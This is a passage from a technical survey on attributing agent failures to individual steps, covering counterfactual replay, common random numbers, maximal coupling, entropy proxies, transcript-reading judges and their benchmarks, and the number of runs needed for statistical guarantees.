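- redraw the action from the agent's unchanged policy;
- force a particular action;
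- replace the result that a tool returned;
- edit the message history that the agent sees;
- switch to a different policy, such as another model, from that step onward.

To find the cause of a failure, the software redraws each step in turn and calculates a confidence interval for the change in the failure rate. Shah recognizes that an early, irrelevant step can have a large effect because replaying the run from there also redraws the decisive step. The software therefore ignores the size of the effects and chooses the latest step whose interval excludes zero, which is the last point where deciding again could have prevented the failure. In the refund example, it chooses the decision to grant the refund, because by the refund step the agent has already committed itself and redrawing can't prevent the failure.

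The result can depend on how many replays the engineer runs. Suppose redrawing a late step rescues 5% of runs. A standard 95% bootstrap interval would rarely exclude zero with 20 replays but almost always would with 200, so running more replays would shift the supposed cause to that later step. Chance events after the last decision can also distort the result. Even if checking had no effect on the research agent's answer, redrawing the decision about whether to check in a failed run would often produce a success by luck, and the rule would select that decision as the cause.

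Redrawing one step at a time also can't divide responsibility between two mistakes when a failure requires both. To do this, Shah estimates Shapley values, the average contributions described in the previous section. The software holds some steps at their recorded actions and redraws the others. A step's share is the average increase in the failure rate when the software also holds that step at its recorded action.

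Shah tested this on an artificial model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, with a third step that has no influence. A redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, so the failure rate is 0.09 if the software redraws both of those steps, 0.3 if it holds one at its recorded mistake, and 1 if it holds both. Holding one mistake therefore adds 0.21, and then holding the other adds 0.7. Either step can be held first, so each step's exact share is the average of the two, 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which sum to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. Redrawing the steps one at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to 1.61, far more than that total.

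In a second artificial model, which had one decisive step, the latest-step rule identified that step. Both tests are useful checks that the software calculates correctly, but neither involved a deployed agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, also point out that Shah does not report how often a replay reproduces the agent's original actions.

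### Three effects of the same step

Shah left open how to isolate a step's own contribution. Mahale addresses this by defining three effects. Each is the average score after redrawing the action at one step, minus the score of the recorded run. They differ in what happens next:

- *Total effect with fresh noise:* every later step draws new random numbers, as in plain replay.
- *Total effect with common random numbers:* every later step reuses its random numbers from the recorded run. Later actions can still change, but only in response to the new action.
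- *Direct effect:* every later action stays exactly as it was in the recorded run.

The *mediated effect* is the second of these minus the third. It measures how much of the step's influence came from changing what the agent did later.

Mahale demonstrates the difference on an artificial chain of four steps, numbered 0 to 3. Steps 0, 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 1 represents retrieving some information, and Step 3 represents a tool call that acts on it. Step 3 copies the choice at Step 1 with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The score is

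y = w × a₁ + (1 − w) × a₃,

where a₁ and a₃ are the choices at Steps 1 and 3, and w = 0.5. Steps 0 and 2 have no effect on anything. In the recorded run, the choices are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the score is 1.

| Step | Role | Fresh noise | Common random numbers | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
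| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Replaying from Step 0 with fresh noise also redraws the retrieval. The retrieval and the tool call are then each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average score is 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself gives the same average. Both effects are therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.50, although Step 0 did nothing and the retrieval largely determined the score. Mahale proves that the two effects are identical in every run of the chain, so no threshold on effect size can separate the two steps.

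With common random numbers, redrawing Step 0 leaves every later choice unchanged, so Step 0's effect is exactly 0. Redrawing the retrieval changes that choice to 0 half the time. The tool call copied the retrieval in the recorded run, and with the same random number it also copies the redrawn choice. The score is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the retrieval's effect is −0.50.

The same approach corrects the ranking for the research agent. In the successful run, the note's effect falls from −0.2 to 0, as long as the agent's later luck doesn't depend on the wording. Redrawing the source picks the wrong one 10% of the time. We found in the previous section that the wrong source would have turned this success into a failure with a probability between 0.75 and 1, so the source's effect is between −0.075 and −0.1.

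### A zero effect doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant

With common random numbers, an irrelevant step in Mahale's chain always has an effect of exactly 0, but a step that did matter can also have an effect of 0. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. If the engineer reuses the tool call's random number, the tool call will also do the opposite of any new retrieval choice. One of the two choices is then always 1 and the other 0, so the score is always 0.5. The retrieval's direct effect is 0.25 in size, but its effect through the tool call cancels this out, so its total effect is exactly 0.

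More replays don't help, because this isn't sampling error. Fresh noise doesn't help either, because its average score is also 0.5, the same as the recorded score. The effects cancel exactly only when the two choices have equal weights, and Mahale found no exact zeros at five other values of w. But a near-cancellation can still hide most of an effect. At w = 0.6, the total effect in these runs would be 0.1 in size, while the direct effect would be 0.3.

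The tool call would also get a zero if q were 1, because redrawing it would always copy the retrieval again. This is the missing measurement that Mahale warned about earlier. Another of Shah's operations can provide it by forcing the tool call to choose 0 in the recorded run, which would lower the score from 1 to 0.5. But the engineer has to decide which action to force, and the result no longer describes what the agent was likely to do.

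### Two rules that select different steps

Mahale compared Shah's latest-step rule with choosing the step with the largest total effect under common random numbers. In 60 simulated runs of the chain, Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. In the other eight, the tool call must have done the opposite of the retrieval, because only then is its effect larger.

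The two rules answer different questions, and both questions are sensible. The outcome wasn't fixed until the tool call, so an engineer should look there for the last chance to intervene. To improve the agent's decisions, the engineer should start with the retrieval, because it usually made the difference to the score. Mahale concludes that anyone who reports a cause has to say which question they answered, and doesn't treat the disagreement as a mistake in Shah's rule.

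However, Shah's rule is sensitive to small amounts of randomness in how a decision is carried out. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing the tool call would have no effect and the rule would select the retrieval. If the tool call departs from the retrieval 10% of the time, the rule selects the tool call, even though the retrieval determines most of what happens. In the refund example, the rule does not select the refund step only because that step follows reliably from the decision before it.

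### How much of the effect passes through later steps

To calculate a direct effect, the engineer has to hold later actions fixed, even if the agent would no longer take them. Suppose a redraw changes the retrieval in Mahale's chain from 1 to 0. The calculation keeps the tool call at 1, although the agent would now choose 1 only 10% of the time. If the tool call copied the retrieval 99% of the time, that figure would fall to 1%. So the more reliably a later step copies an earlier one, the less realistic the comparison becomes. Shah's Shapley values have a similar problem, since they also combine redrawn early steps with recorded later ones.

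Mahale recommends separately reporting how plausible the fixed actions are in replays where the redrawn action changed and in replays where it didn't. Averaging the two would hide the problem, because in this chain the average is 50% whatever the value of q.

A natural next step is to calculate the *mediated share*, the size of the mediated effect divided by the size of the total effect. For the retrieval, this is 0.25 / 0.50, or half. But the result isn't always a share. Suppose a retrieved document directly supports approving a loan but also leads a later verification step to raise a warning. Mahale represents this kind of conflict by changing the score to

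y = 0.2 × a₁ − 0.8 × a₃.

The recorded run now scores −0.6. Redrawing the retrieval with common random numbers gives an average of −0.3, a total effect of +0.3. Holding the tool call at 1 gives an average of −0.7, a direct effect of −0.1. The mediated effect is therefore 0.3 − (−0.1) = +0.4, and the "share" is 0.4 / 0.3 = 4/3.

Mahale had planned to rank steps by this ratio, and acknowledges that statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1990s. That ranking would put a step with two opposing effects above one whose entire effect passes through later steps. Mahale's solution is to leave the ratio undefined when the direct and total effects have opposite signs, or when the direct effect is larger than the total, and to report how often this happens.

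Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the effect differently. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The researchers estimate that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. They attribute about 54% of this effect to how the different treatment would have changed the patient's condition, and 46% to how the clinician and the AI would have responded. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses deserves only 73.5% of the blame.

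Percentages like these depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose a run succeeds only if the retrieval and the tool call are both right, and the tool call always copies the retrieval. Making the retrieval wrong turns a success into a failure. Mahale's method keeps the tool call right, and the run still fails, so the whole effect counts as direct. Triantafyllou and colleagues' method starts by making only the tool call wrong, as it would be after a wrong retrieval. The run fails again, so the whole effect counts as passing through the tool call. Both calculations give the correct total but divide it in opposite ways. The division is unambiguous only when the two influences add together, as they do in Mahale's chain.

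### Reusing random numbers after the runs diverge

Common random numbers are easy to use in a four-step chain but harder to use with a real agent, because restoring a saved state may not reproduce the random events that followed it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent and tools that fail at random. They restored 24 saved states, and the restored copies always agreed with one another. Yet the copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers, and saving that position as well removed every difference. The final scores never changed, so comparing only those would have missed the problem.

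Starting both runs with the same stream of random numbers isn't enough either. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of an epidemic simulation with a placebo vaccine. The program draws one extra random number to check whether the vaccine worked. This shifts every later number by one place, so people recover at different times and infect different contacts, even though the vaccine does nothing. The solution is to calculate each random number from a label for the event that uses it, instead of taking the next one in the stream.

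*Luck Is Not Skill* applies this to tool failures. The label contains the tool, the item it acts on and how many times the agent has made that call. It omits the exact wording of the request, so rewording a request doesn't change the random draw. For the model's own text, Mahale would label each draw by the run, the step and the replicate. But if the agent inserts an extra search after the changed action, it will reach the same decision one step later, and this label would then match the wrong events.

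A further difficulty with language models is that the same random number can pick a different token when the context changes, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens change too. One common way to pick a token is to lay these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and choose the token whose interval contains a random number. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the recorded run, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the altered one. The second token's probability is unchanged, but its interval moves from 0.5–0.8 to 0.4–0.7. The same random number picks the same token in both runs only 80% of the time.

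The best possible agreement is 90%, the sum of the smaller probability for each token: 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2. In general it is 1 − d, where d is the *total variation distance*, or half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A method known as *maximal coupling* achieves this by keeping the recorded token whenever possible:

1. If the token is at least as likely as before, keep it.
2. If it is less likely, keep it with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one.
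3. Otherwise, choose among the tokens that became more likely, in proportion to how much each one gained.

Mahale found that two draws agreed much more often under maximal coupling than when they reused the same random number. With 32 tokens and a distance of 0.18, the draws agreed 82% of the time under maximal coupling and 41% with a reused random number. With 100,000 tokens, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary, agreement stayed at 82% under maximal coupling but fell as low as 0.4% with a reused random number. These tests used artificial probabilities rather than a language model, and Mahale considers only the 82% figure general.

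Maximal coupling requires the token probabilities from both runs, so the engineer has to save or recalculate them. The Gumbel-max rule from the previous section needs only the random numbers. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove that it picks the same token in both runs at least (1 − d) / (1 + d) of the time, for any vocabulary size. At a distance of 0.18, that is at least 69%, and the exact figure for the three-token example is 87%. Mahale didn't test this rule, but it seems a good compromise when nobody saved the probabilities.

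Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, tried the Gumbel-max rule on two models with about 8 billion parameters each. They replaced a token in answers to 2,000 prompts and had the models rewrite the rest. Reusing the random numbers kept the new text closer to the original than drawing fresh ones, but the texts still diverged. In one story, changing a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve left the next few lines almost unchanged, but the ending changed from lonely regret to a reunion with a lost love. Small differences accumulate quickly. If each token agreed 99% of the time, 100 tokens in a row would all agree only 37% of the time.

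Common random numbers are still useful when the runs only partly agree. They leave each run's average score unchanged but can reduce the noise in the difference between the scores. For the research agent's decision whether to check, the variance of the difference is 0.30 when the two runs use separate random numbers. It falls to 0.16 when they share one and each run's answer is right if that number is below the run's success rate. The engineer would then need about half as many pairs of runs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing language models on standard tests took up to 75% fewer samples when the models shared random numbers.

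Attributing the outcome of a single run is harder because, as in the previous section, the answer depends on how the agent's software uses its random numbers. Maximal coupling is a reasonable choice that keeps the altered run as close as possible to the recorded one, but it may not match how the software uses them. Even if the random numbers are recorded, a hosted model may respond differently because of how its servers process requests. Mahale notes that developers can't create this record afterward, and that the European Union's AI Act doesn't require them to keep it.

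## Cheap proxies and judges that read the transcript

Replay is too slow for many purposes. Bogdan and colleagues needed about 14,000 runs to measure how much each sentence mattered in one average chain of reasoning, and an overseer who has to decide during a run whether to step in can't wait for even a few replays. Engineers therefore often use a *proxy*, a quantity that is quick to compute and they hope tracks importance. After a failure, they may instead ask a language model to read the transcript and name the step that went wrong.

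### How unsure the agent is

The cheapest proxies use only the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions. One is the entropy,

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s),

which is 0 bits if the agent always takes the same action and grows as it spreads its probability over more options.

Researchers disagree about whether high or low entropy indicates an important decision. *ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods that start extra runs at high-entropy tokens, which makes sense if the agent is undecided at points where its choice changes what happens next. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead treats a state as important if its entropy is low, because the policy then strongly favors some actions over others. This is plausible for a well-trained agent, since training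 gives it a reason to settle on one action mainly where the choice affects the reward.

A similar proxy is the margin between the policy's highest and lowest action scores. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes labeling a state critical when this margin exceeds a threshold. The formula resembles the Q-value spread, but a policy's scores show how strongly the agent prefers an action, not how much it gains by taking it.

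Suppose the research agent has eight equally likely ways to word its note. The proxies then give these results:

| Decision | Q-value spread | Entropy | Margin in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a source | 0.6 | 0.47 bits | 0.8 |
| Word a note | 0 | 3 bits | 0 |
| Finish | 0.2 | 1 bit | 0 |

Treating high entropy as a sign of importance ranks the three decisions in reverse order. Treating low entropy as the sign ranks them correctly, but only because this agent varies its wording of the note. If it always wrote the note the same way, the entropy would be 0, and the note would seem to be the most important decision. The margin gives the check the same score as the note, because the agent is equally likely to check or not, even though checking raises the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points.

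Neither proxy can distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct choice. An agent that picks the wrong source 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, the same as an agent that picks the right source 99 times in 100. Flagging high-entropy decisions would miss the mistake, while flagging low-entropy decisions would catch it along with everything else the agent does confidently, including most of what it does right. Shen and colleagues did find higher entropy in critical states, but their measure of criticality can't identify confident mistakes either. Detecting them requires some information about outcomes.

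### Learning importance from outcomes

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, learn which steps matter from recorded games and their final rewards. They don't need the agent's policy or its Q-values. The method has three stages:

1. A neural network converts the state and action at each step into a list of numbers.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, turns each list into a single number fₜ. It takes into account how similar the steps are, and how similar the games are as a whole.
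3. A linear regression predicts the final reward as y = Σₜ wₜ fₜ, plus noise.

The weight wₜ measures the importance of step t. In the main version, the weights are the same for every game, so they can identify important steps but not important situations. This is reasonable for games that unfold much the same way each time, but it would work badly for a language-model agent that makes its key decision at step 5 in one run and step 50 in another. Guo and colleagues also offer a variant with separate weights for each game, and *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method, AIRS, that estimates each state's contribution within a run.

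A step can also predict the result without causing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE gave the most importance to the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the agent being out of position, which earlier moves probably caused.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, change the agent's actions instead of only observing them. They train a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether to let the agent's action through or replace it with a random one. The mask has to replace as many actions as it can while minimizing

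|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the average total reward. If the mask tends to leave the agent's action alone in some state, that state is important. In Pong, this happens when the ball approaches the agent's paddle. Training the mask takes many games, but afterward it can score a new state immediately.

The method would work poorly for a language model, because random text would ruin almost any step, so nearly every step would look important. The mask also replaces many actions in the same game, so its score for one step depends on what it does at the others. Suppose the research agent ran two checks, either of which would catch a mistake. The mask could then replace one check without harm and mark only the other as important. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, in which the mask misses important states because their effects on the reward offset each other.

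### What a fidelity test can miss

Guo and colleagues designed a test of whether the flagged steps really affect the result:

1. Take the K steps with the highest importance in a recorded game, and find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to that stretch.
3. Take random actions during the stretch, then let the agent finish the game.
4. Compare the final reward with the original one.

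The score is log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max), where l is the length of the stretch, T is the length of the game, d is the change in reward and d_max is the largest change possible. A lower score is better because it means a short stretch made a large difference. EDGE scored best in all three main games, including Pong. StateMask later beat EDGE and two measures based on the agent's learned values in a wider set of games, including StarCraft II.

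Cheng and colleagues also forced agents to act randomly at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's choices and 63 with EDGE's. In the card game DouDizhu, it fell by 30 points with StateMask's choices but by only 0.25 with EDGE's, so the steps that EDGE selected there hardly mattered. This kind of test is good at exposing steps that a method wrongly ranks as important.

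The test is much worse at finding important decisions that a method overlooked. In a 100-step game, for example, there might be two separate five-step stretches where random actions in either one change the reward by half the maximum. One method flags both stretches, while another flags the first stretch and five harmless steps scattered through the game. The test uses only one five-step stretch for each method, so both score log(0.05 / 0.5), or −2.3, even though the second method missed one of the two important stretches. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several stretches, but this still wouldn't randomize the actions at any step that a method failed to flag.

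To find overlooked decisions, a researcher has to disturb the steps that a method rates as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, where they let the mask randomize those steps in 500 games and compared the average reward with the original agent's. The rewards differed by 5% on average across ten tasks, and by 15% in the worst case. This is better evidence that StateMask overlooks few important decisions, because randomizing one would usually change the reward. But gains and losses can cancel out, and random actions can easily fail to trigger a rare disaster.

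### Judges that name the decisive step

A language model can look for the cause of a failure by reading the transcript, which takes far less time than replaying every step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the standard benchmark for these judges, called Who&When. The judge has to identify the decisive error, the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the data as 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, 126 from the CaptainAgent system and 58 from Magentic-One. The best method in the original 2025 paper identified the step labeled as the decisive error in only about 14% of runs.

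*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines correcting an error as replacing the action at that step with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps the same, and assuming that the rest of the run unfolds correctly. Taken literally, the last condition can make a mistake count as decisive even if the agent later repaired it. Suppose an agent misreads a file at step 3, corrects itself at step 6, and fails because of an unrelated mistake at step 20. If step 3 had been right and everything after it had gone well, the run would have succeeded, so step 3 is the earliest decisive error under this definition, although its effects were gone by step 6. Qi and colleagues told their annotators to exclude mistakes that the agent later repaired.

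Such mistakes are common. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 381 errors, or about eight per run. Of the 331 that were not decisive, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% lasted until the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect on later decisions. A judge therefore has to find the errors and also work out which one was decisive. Qi and colleagues' system, TrajDebug, looks for steps that contradict the instructions or earlier observations, and has to quote both sides of each contradiction. It then tracks whether the agent repaired each error and whether the error left a lasting effect. A language model picks the decisive error from those that remain.

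In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on more than 2,000 labeled failures. To label a failed run, they gave another model the correct answer and had it propose a correction for each step in turn. After each correction, they reran the task from that step. They labeled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error.

Each of these new runs also involves new randomness, so, as in the previous section, a run can succeed by luck alone and make a harmless step look responsible for the original failure.

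*FALAT* (2026) describes another system that searches for the decisive step, and finds that a larger model alone doesn't reliably help. These are the shares of Who&When runs in which each method named exactly the labeled step:

| Method | CaptainAgent, 126 runs | Magentic-One, 58 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
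| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| TrajDebug | 48.4% | 22.4% |

Accuracy has clearly improved since the original paper, but the second column can't show which recent method is best, because the difference between 22.4% and 29.1% is only about four runs. The scores in the first column are also less impressive than they look. The CaptainAgent runs average nine steps, and a random guess in a nine-step run is right 11% of the time.

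Judges have more trouble finding the right step in longer runs. Qi and colleagues collected 486 new failures and had three people label each one. On tasks that involved tools and conversations with users, where runs averaged 29 steps, seven models asked directly named the right step 42% to 53% of the time. On programming tasks, where runs averaged 120 steps, the models were right 7% to 17% of the time, and TrajDebug was right 24% of the time. The annotators also agreed less on the programming tasks, which suggests that some of those failures have no obvious single cause. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the figures may understate what judges can do now.

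When *FALAT*'s method is wrong, its answer is usually close to the labeled step, which may be all an engineer needs and still saves reading the whole transcript. A bigger limitation is that every run in these benchmarks has one labeled step, and a judge has to pick one. The method in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses less compute, but it also picks one step, the one with the lowest score. If a run failed because of a hundred small errors, these methods would still pick only one of them.

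One way to test a judge without labels is to act on its answer. Liu and colleagues had two models each pick a step in each of 100 failed text searches and 100 failed visual searches, and propose a different action there. When the agent continued from the new action, it succeeded in 6% to 9% of the text searches, compared with 4% when it continued from its original action. In the visual searches, it succeeded in 17% to 23%, compared with 11%. The improvement in the text searches is small enough that it could be chance. Even the larger improvement in the visual searches doesn't show that the judges picked the decisive step, because a stronger model's advice might have helped at many other steps too.

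### Labels that give the answer away

Human labels are expensive and partly subjective, so some newer benchmarks create failures on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 of them. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly, injects an error at the next step and lets the agent continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs that then fail and labels the injected step as the decisive error.

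This gives each failure a known starting point, but if the later steps draw fresh random numbers, the benchmark also keeps runs in which a harmless change was followed by bad luck.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) reports a more serious problem. One part of Who&When Pro has 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that carries out household tasks in a text game. The benchmark's software injects an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and the steps after that contain no reasoning. In 310 of the runs, the labeled step is the last one with any recorded reasoning. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time without reading the text. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the full transcripts and scored between 56% and 59%.

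Those three models didn't seem to rely on this clue. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, GPT-4.1 lost 4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels did rely on it. Both scored at least 99.7% on the original transcripts, so anyone comparing only those scores would have chosen them as judges. With the added reasoning, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36.

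The wording of the injected steps is also often enough to identify them. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without comparing it with other steps. It found the labeled step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95% of the 3,276 runs by another system, smolagents. This is surprising because many of the errors should be visible only in context. In one run, for example, the agent decides that it has accounted for a book it never found, and a judge should need the earlier steps to know that this is false. Xu and Gao acknowledge that they can't tell whether the classifier picks up traces of the injection or the mistakes are obvious from the text.

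In other parts of the benchmark, the position of the step is enough. For each agent system, Xu and Gao chose between always naming the last step and always naming the second-to-last. This was right in 51% of the benchmark's 6,257 text runs. Using their classifier for ALFAgent and smolagents and the position rule for the other six systems finds the labeled step in about 79% of the text runs, without comparing any two steps. A judge that scores 75% on this set may therefore have done no real debugging. *ReCast* uses the same 6,257 runs for training and testing, so its results are hard to interpret without comparing them to these simple rules.

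Results on injected errors may not carry over to errors that agents make on their own. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. A classifier that sees only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50% accuracy. The classifier scored 66% on injected failures but only 20% on natural ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 48% and 55%. Part of this difference may come from the type of task, since all the programming failures were injected. Still, a different mix of failures would have changed which method looked better, so accuracy on natural failures matters most for debugging real agents. Even on natural failures, a judge may be scored as wrong for blaming a step that contributed to the failure but isn't the labeled one.

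## Statistical guarantees about one decision's importance

A proxy or a judge can identify a decision that seems to matter, but neither comes with an error rate for that decision. Someone who wants to stop reviewing a step, or to state publicly that it caused a failure, needs a *certificate*, a statement about the step's importance that holds with a stated probability, under stated assumptions, after a finite number of runs.

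### What a certificate has to state

Suppose an engineer restores the research agent's state just after it has picked the right source. The engineer makes the agent check its answer in 250 runs and skip the check in another 250. If 90% of the first group and 70% of the second succeed, the standard 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.13 to 0.27. The engineer could then certify that in this state, with this agent finishing the run, a check raises the probability of success by 0.13 to 0.27. The full certificate would also include the method's error rate (about 5% of its intervals are wrong) and its assumptions (independent runs and an exact copy of the saved state).

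The choice of quantity to estimate has the largest effect on the number of runs needed, and can change it by a factor of 100. Comparing the right source with the wrong one, where the success rates are 0.8 and 0.2, takes about seven runs of each. Comparing the right source with a fresh draw from the agent's own policy, where the rates are 0.8 and 0.74, takes about 770 runs of each.

The population is the set of situations that the claim covers. Replaying one saved state 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that state only. A claim about an agent's runs in general requires sampling many runs, and 100 replays from each of ten runs is still a sample of only ten runs.

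The error rate can apply to each decision or to a whole list of decisions, and the difference is large when the list is long. The certificate also assumes that the agent stays the same. If the developer updates the model, a different policy finishes the run, and the certificate no longer applies.

### How many runs it takes

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. With 95% confidence and 80% power, the number of runs needed for each action is approximately

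n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the success rates after the two actions. The 1.96 sets the confidence and the 0.84 sets the power. The last column below shows the number needed when an engineer tests 100 steps at once.

| Comparison | Success rates | Runs per action, one test | Runs per action, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right source or wrong source | 0.8 and 0.2 | 7 | 17 |
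| Check or no check | 0.9 and 0.7 | 59 | 140 |
| Difference of 0.1 | near 0.5 | 390 | 930 |
| Right source or a redraw | 0.8 and 0.74 | 770 | 1,830 |
| Difference of 0.05 | near 0.5 | 1,570 | 3,740 |
| Failure rate doubles | 0.99 and 0.98 | 2,300 | 5,510 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The last row is discouraging for safety, because a step that doubles a 1% failure rate could matter a great deal in a large deployment. The 2,300 runs of each action would contain only about 23 failures for one action and 46 for the other, and the failures carry most of the information.

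Testing many steps requires more data per step because each test is another chance of a false alarm. If none of 100 steps had any effect, testing each with 95% confidence would flag about five of them. With independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.4%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so the threshold for each step becomes 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. This replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 3.48 and limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

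Detecting a difference of 0.1 between success rates near 0.5 takes about 930 runs per action with the corrected test. Testing two actions at each of 100 steps therefore requires about 187,000 runs. If the steps belong to one 100-step run, each replay covers half of it on average, so the agent would take more than nine million steps. Even then, the test would miss one in five of the steps where the choice of action changes the success rate by 0.1. An engineer who can tolerate some mistakes can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged steps. This takes fewer runs if many steps matter, but reduces the number only slightly if just one or two do.

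To show that a step is unimportant, an engineer needs a confidence interval for its effect that lies entirely within a range they consider negligible. A test that finds no significant effect isn't enough. If two actions have the same success rate near 0.5, it takes about 525 runs of each to have an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference in success rates lies between −0.1 and 0.1. By this standard, showing that one decision doesn't matter takes more runs than showing that another does.

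### Stopping early and testing the largest effect

Stopping as soon as the answer is clear saves runs, since a gap of 0.6 needs far fewer than a gap of 0.1. But if an engineer repeatedly checks an ordinary 95% interval and stops when it excludes zero, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, a step with no effect produces a false alarm about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

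The simplest solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and count each one as a separate test. Ten checks at each of 100 steps make 1,000 tests. This raises the maximum from about 930 runs per action to about 1,200, but the engineer can stop early at any step with a large effect. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, use this correction to decide when a medical risk model has enough data. In their simulations, repeated checks invalidated the ordinary interval's guarantee, and the correction restored it. For unlimited checking, statisticians have developed *confidence sequences*, wider intervals that remain valid however often someone checks.

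Foo and Chang's method sorts patients into those whose risk is certainly above a threshold, those certainly below it, and those still undecided. They tested a rule that stopped when few patients in the whole population were undecided. Most patients were plainly at low risk, so the rule stopped while more than half of those who might need a referral were still undecided. A rule based only on this group had still not been met after 300,000 births in US data on infant deaths. An evaluator who stops after settling 95% of an agent's steps could also stop too soon if the steps that matter are in the other 5%.

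Reporting the largest of many measured effects exaggerates its size, just as noise inflates the Q-value spread. Suppose an engineer tests 100 steps that have no effect, with success rates near 0.5 and 390 runs per action. The largest measured difference will be about 0.10 on average, which is the size that 390 runs are supposed to detect. Using fresh runs for the final estimate again solves the problem. These runs test only the selected step, so the result needs no correction for the other 99.

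The engineer could also use fewer runs by screening all 100 steps with 50 runs per action, for a total of 10,000, and then testing the step that looked most important with 780 fresh runs. The screening would almost always find a step with a gap of 0.6, but it would rarely distinguish a gap of 0.1 from noise. The fresh test provides a guarantee only for the selected step and doesn't show whether other steps matter too.

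### Nearly equal actions

The calculations above compare two actions that the engineer chose in advance. The Q-value spread instead depends on which action is best, and a measure that assumes optimal play afterward depends on the best action at every later step. Both measures take a maximum over actions, and the usual confidence interval for a maximum can fail when the best actions have nearly equal values.

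Suppose ten wordings of the research agent's note are equally good. An engineer estimates the success rate of each and reports the highest estimate, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being too high by more than that, so the interval contains the true success rate about 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 78% of the time. With 100 wordings, this falls to 8%. More runs per wording don't help, because they shrink the errors and the interval in the same proportion. If one wording were clearly better than the rest, the same interval would contain its true success rate 95% of the time.

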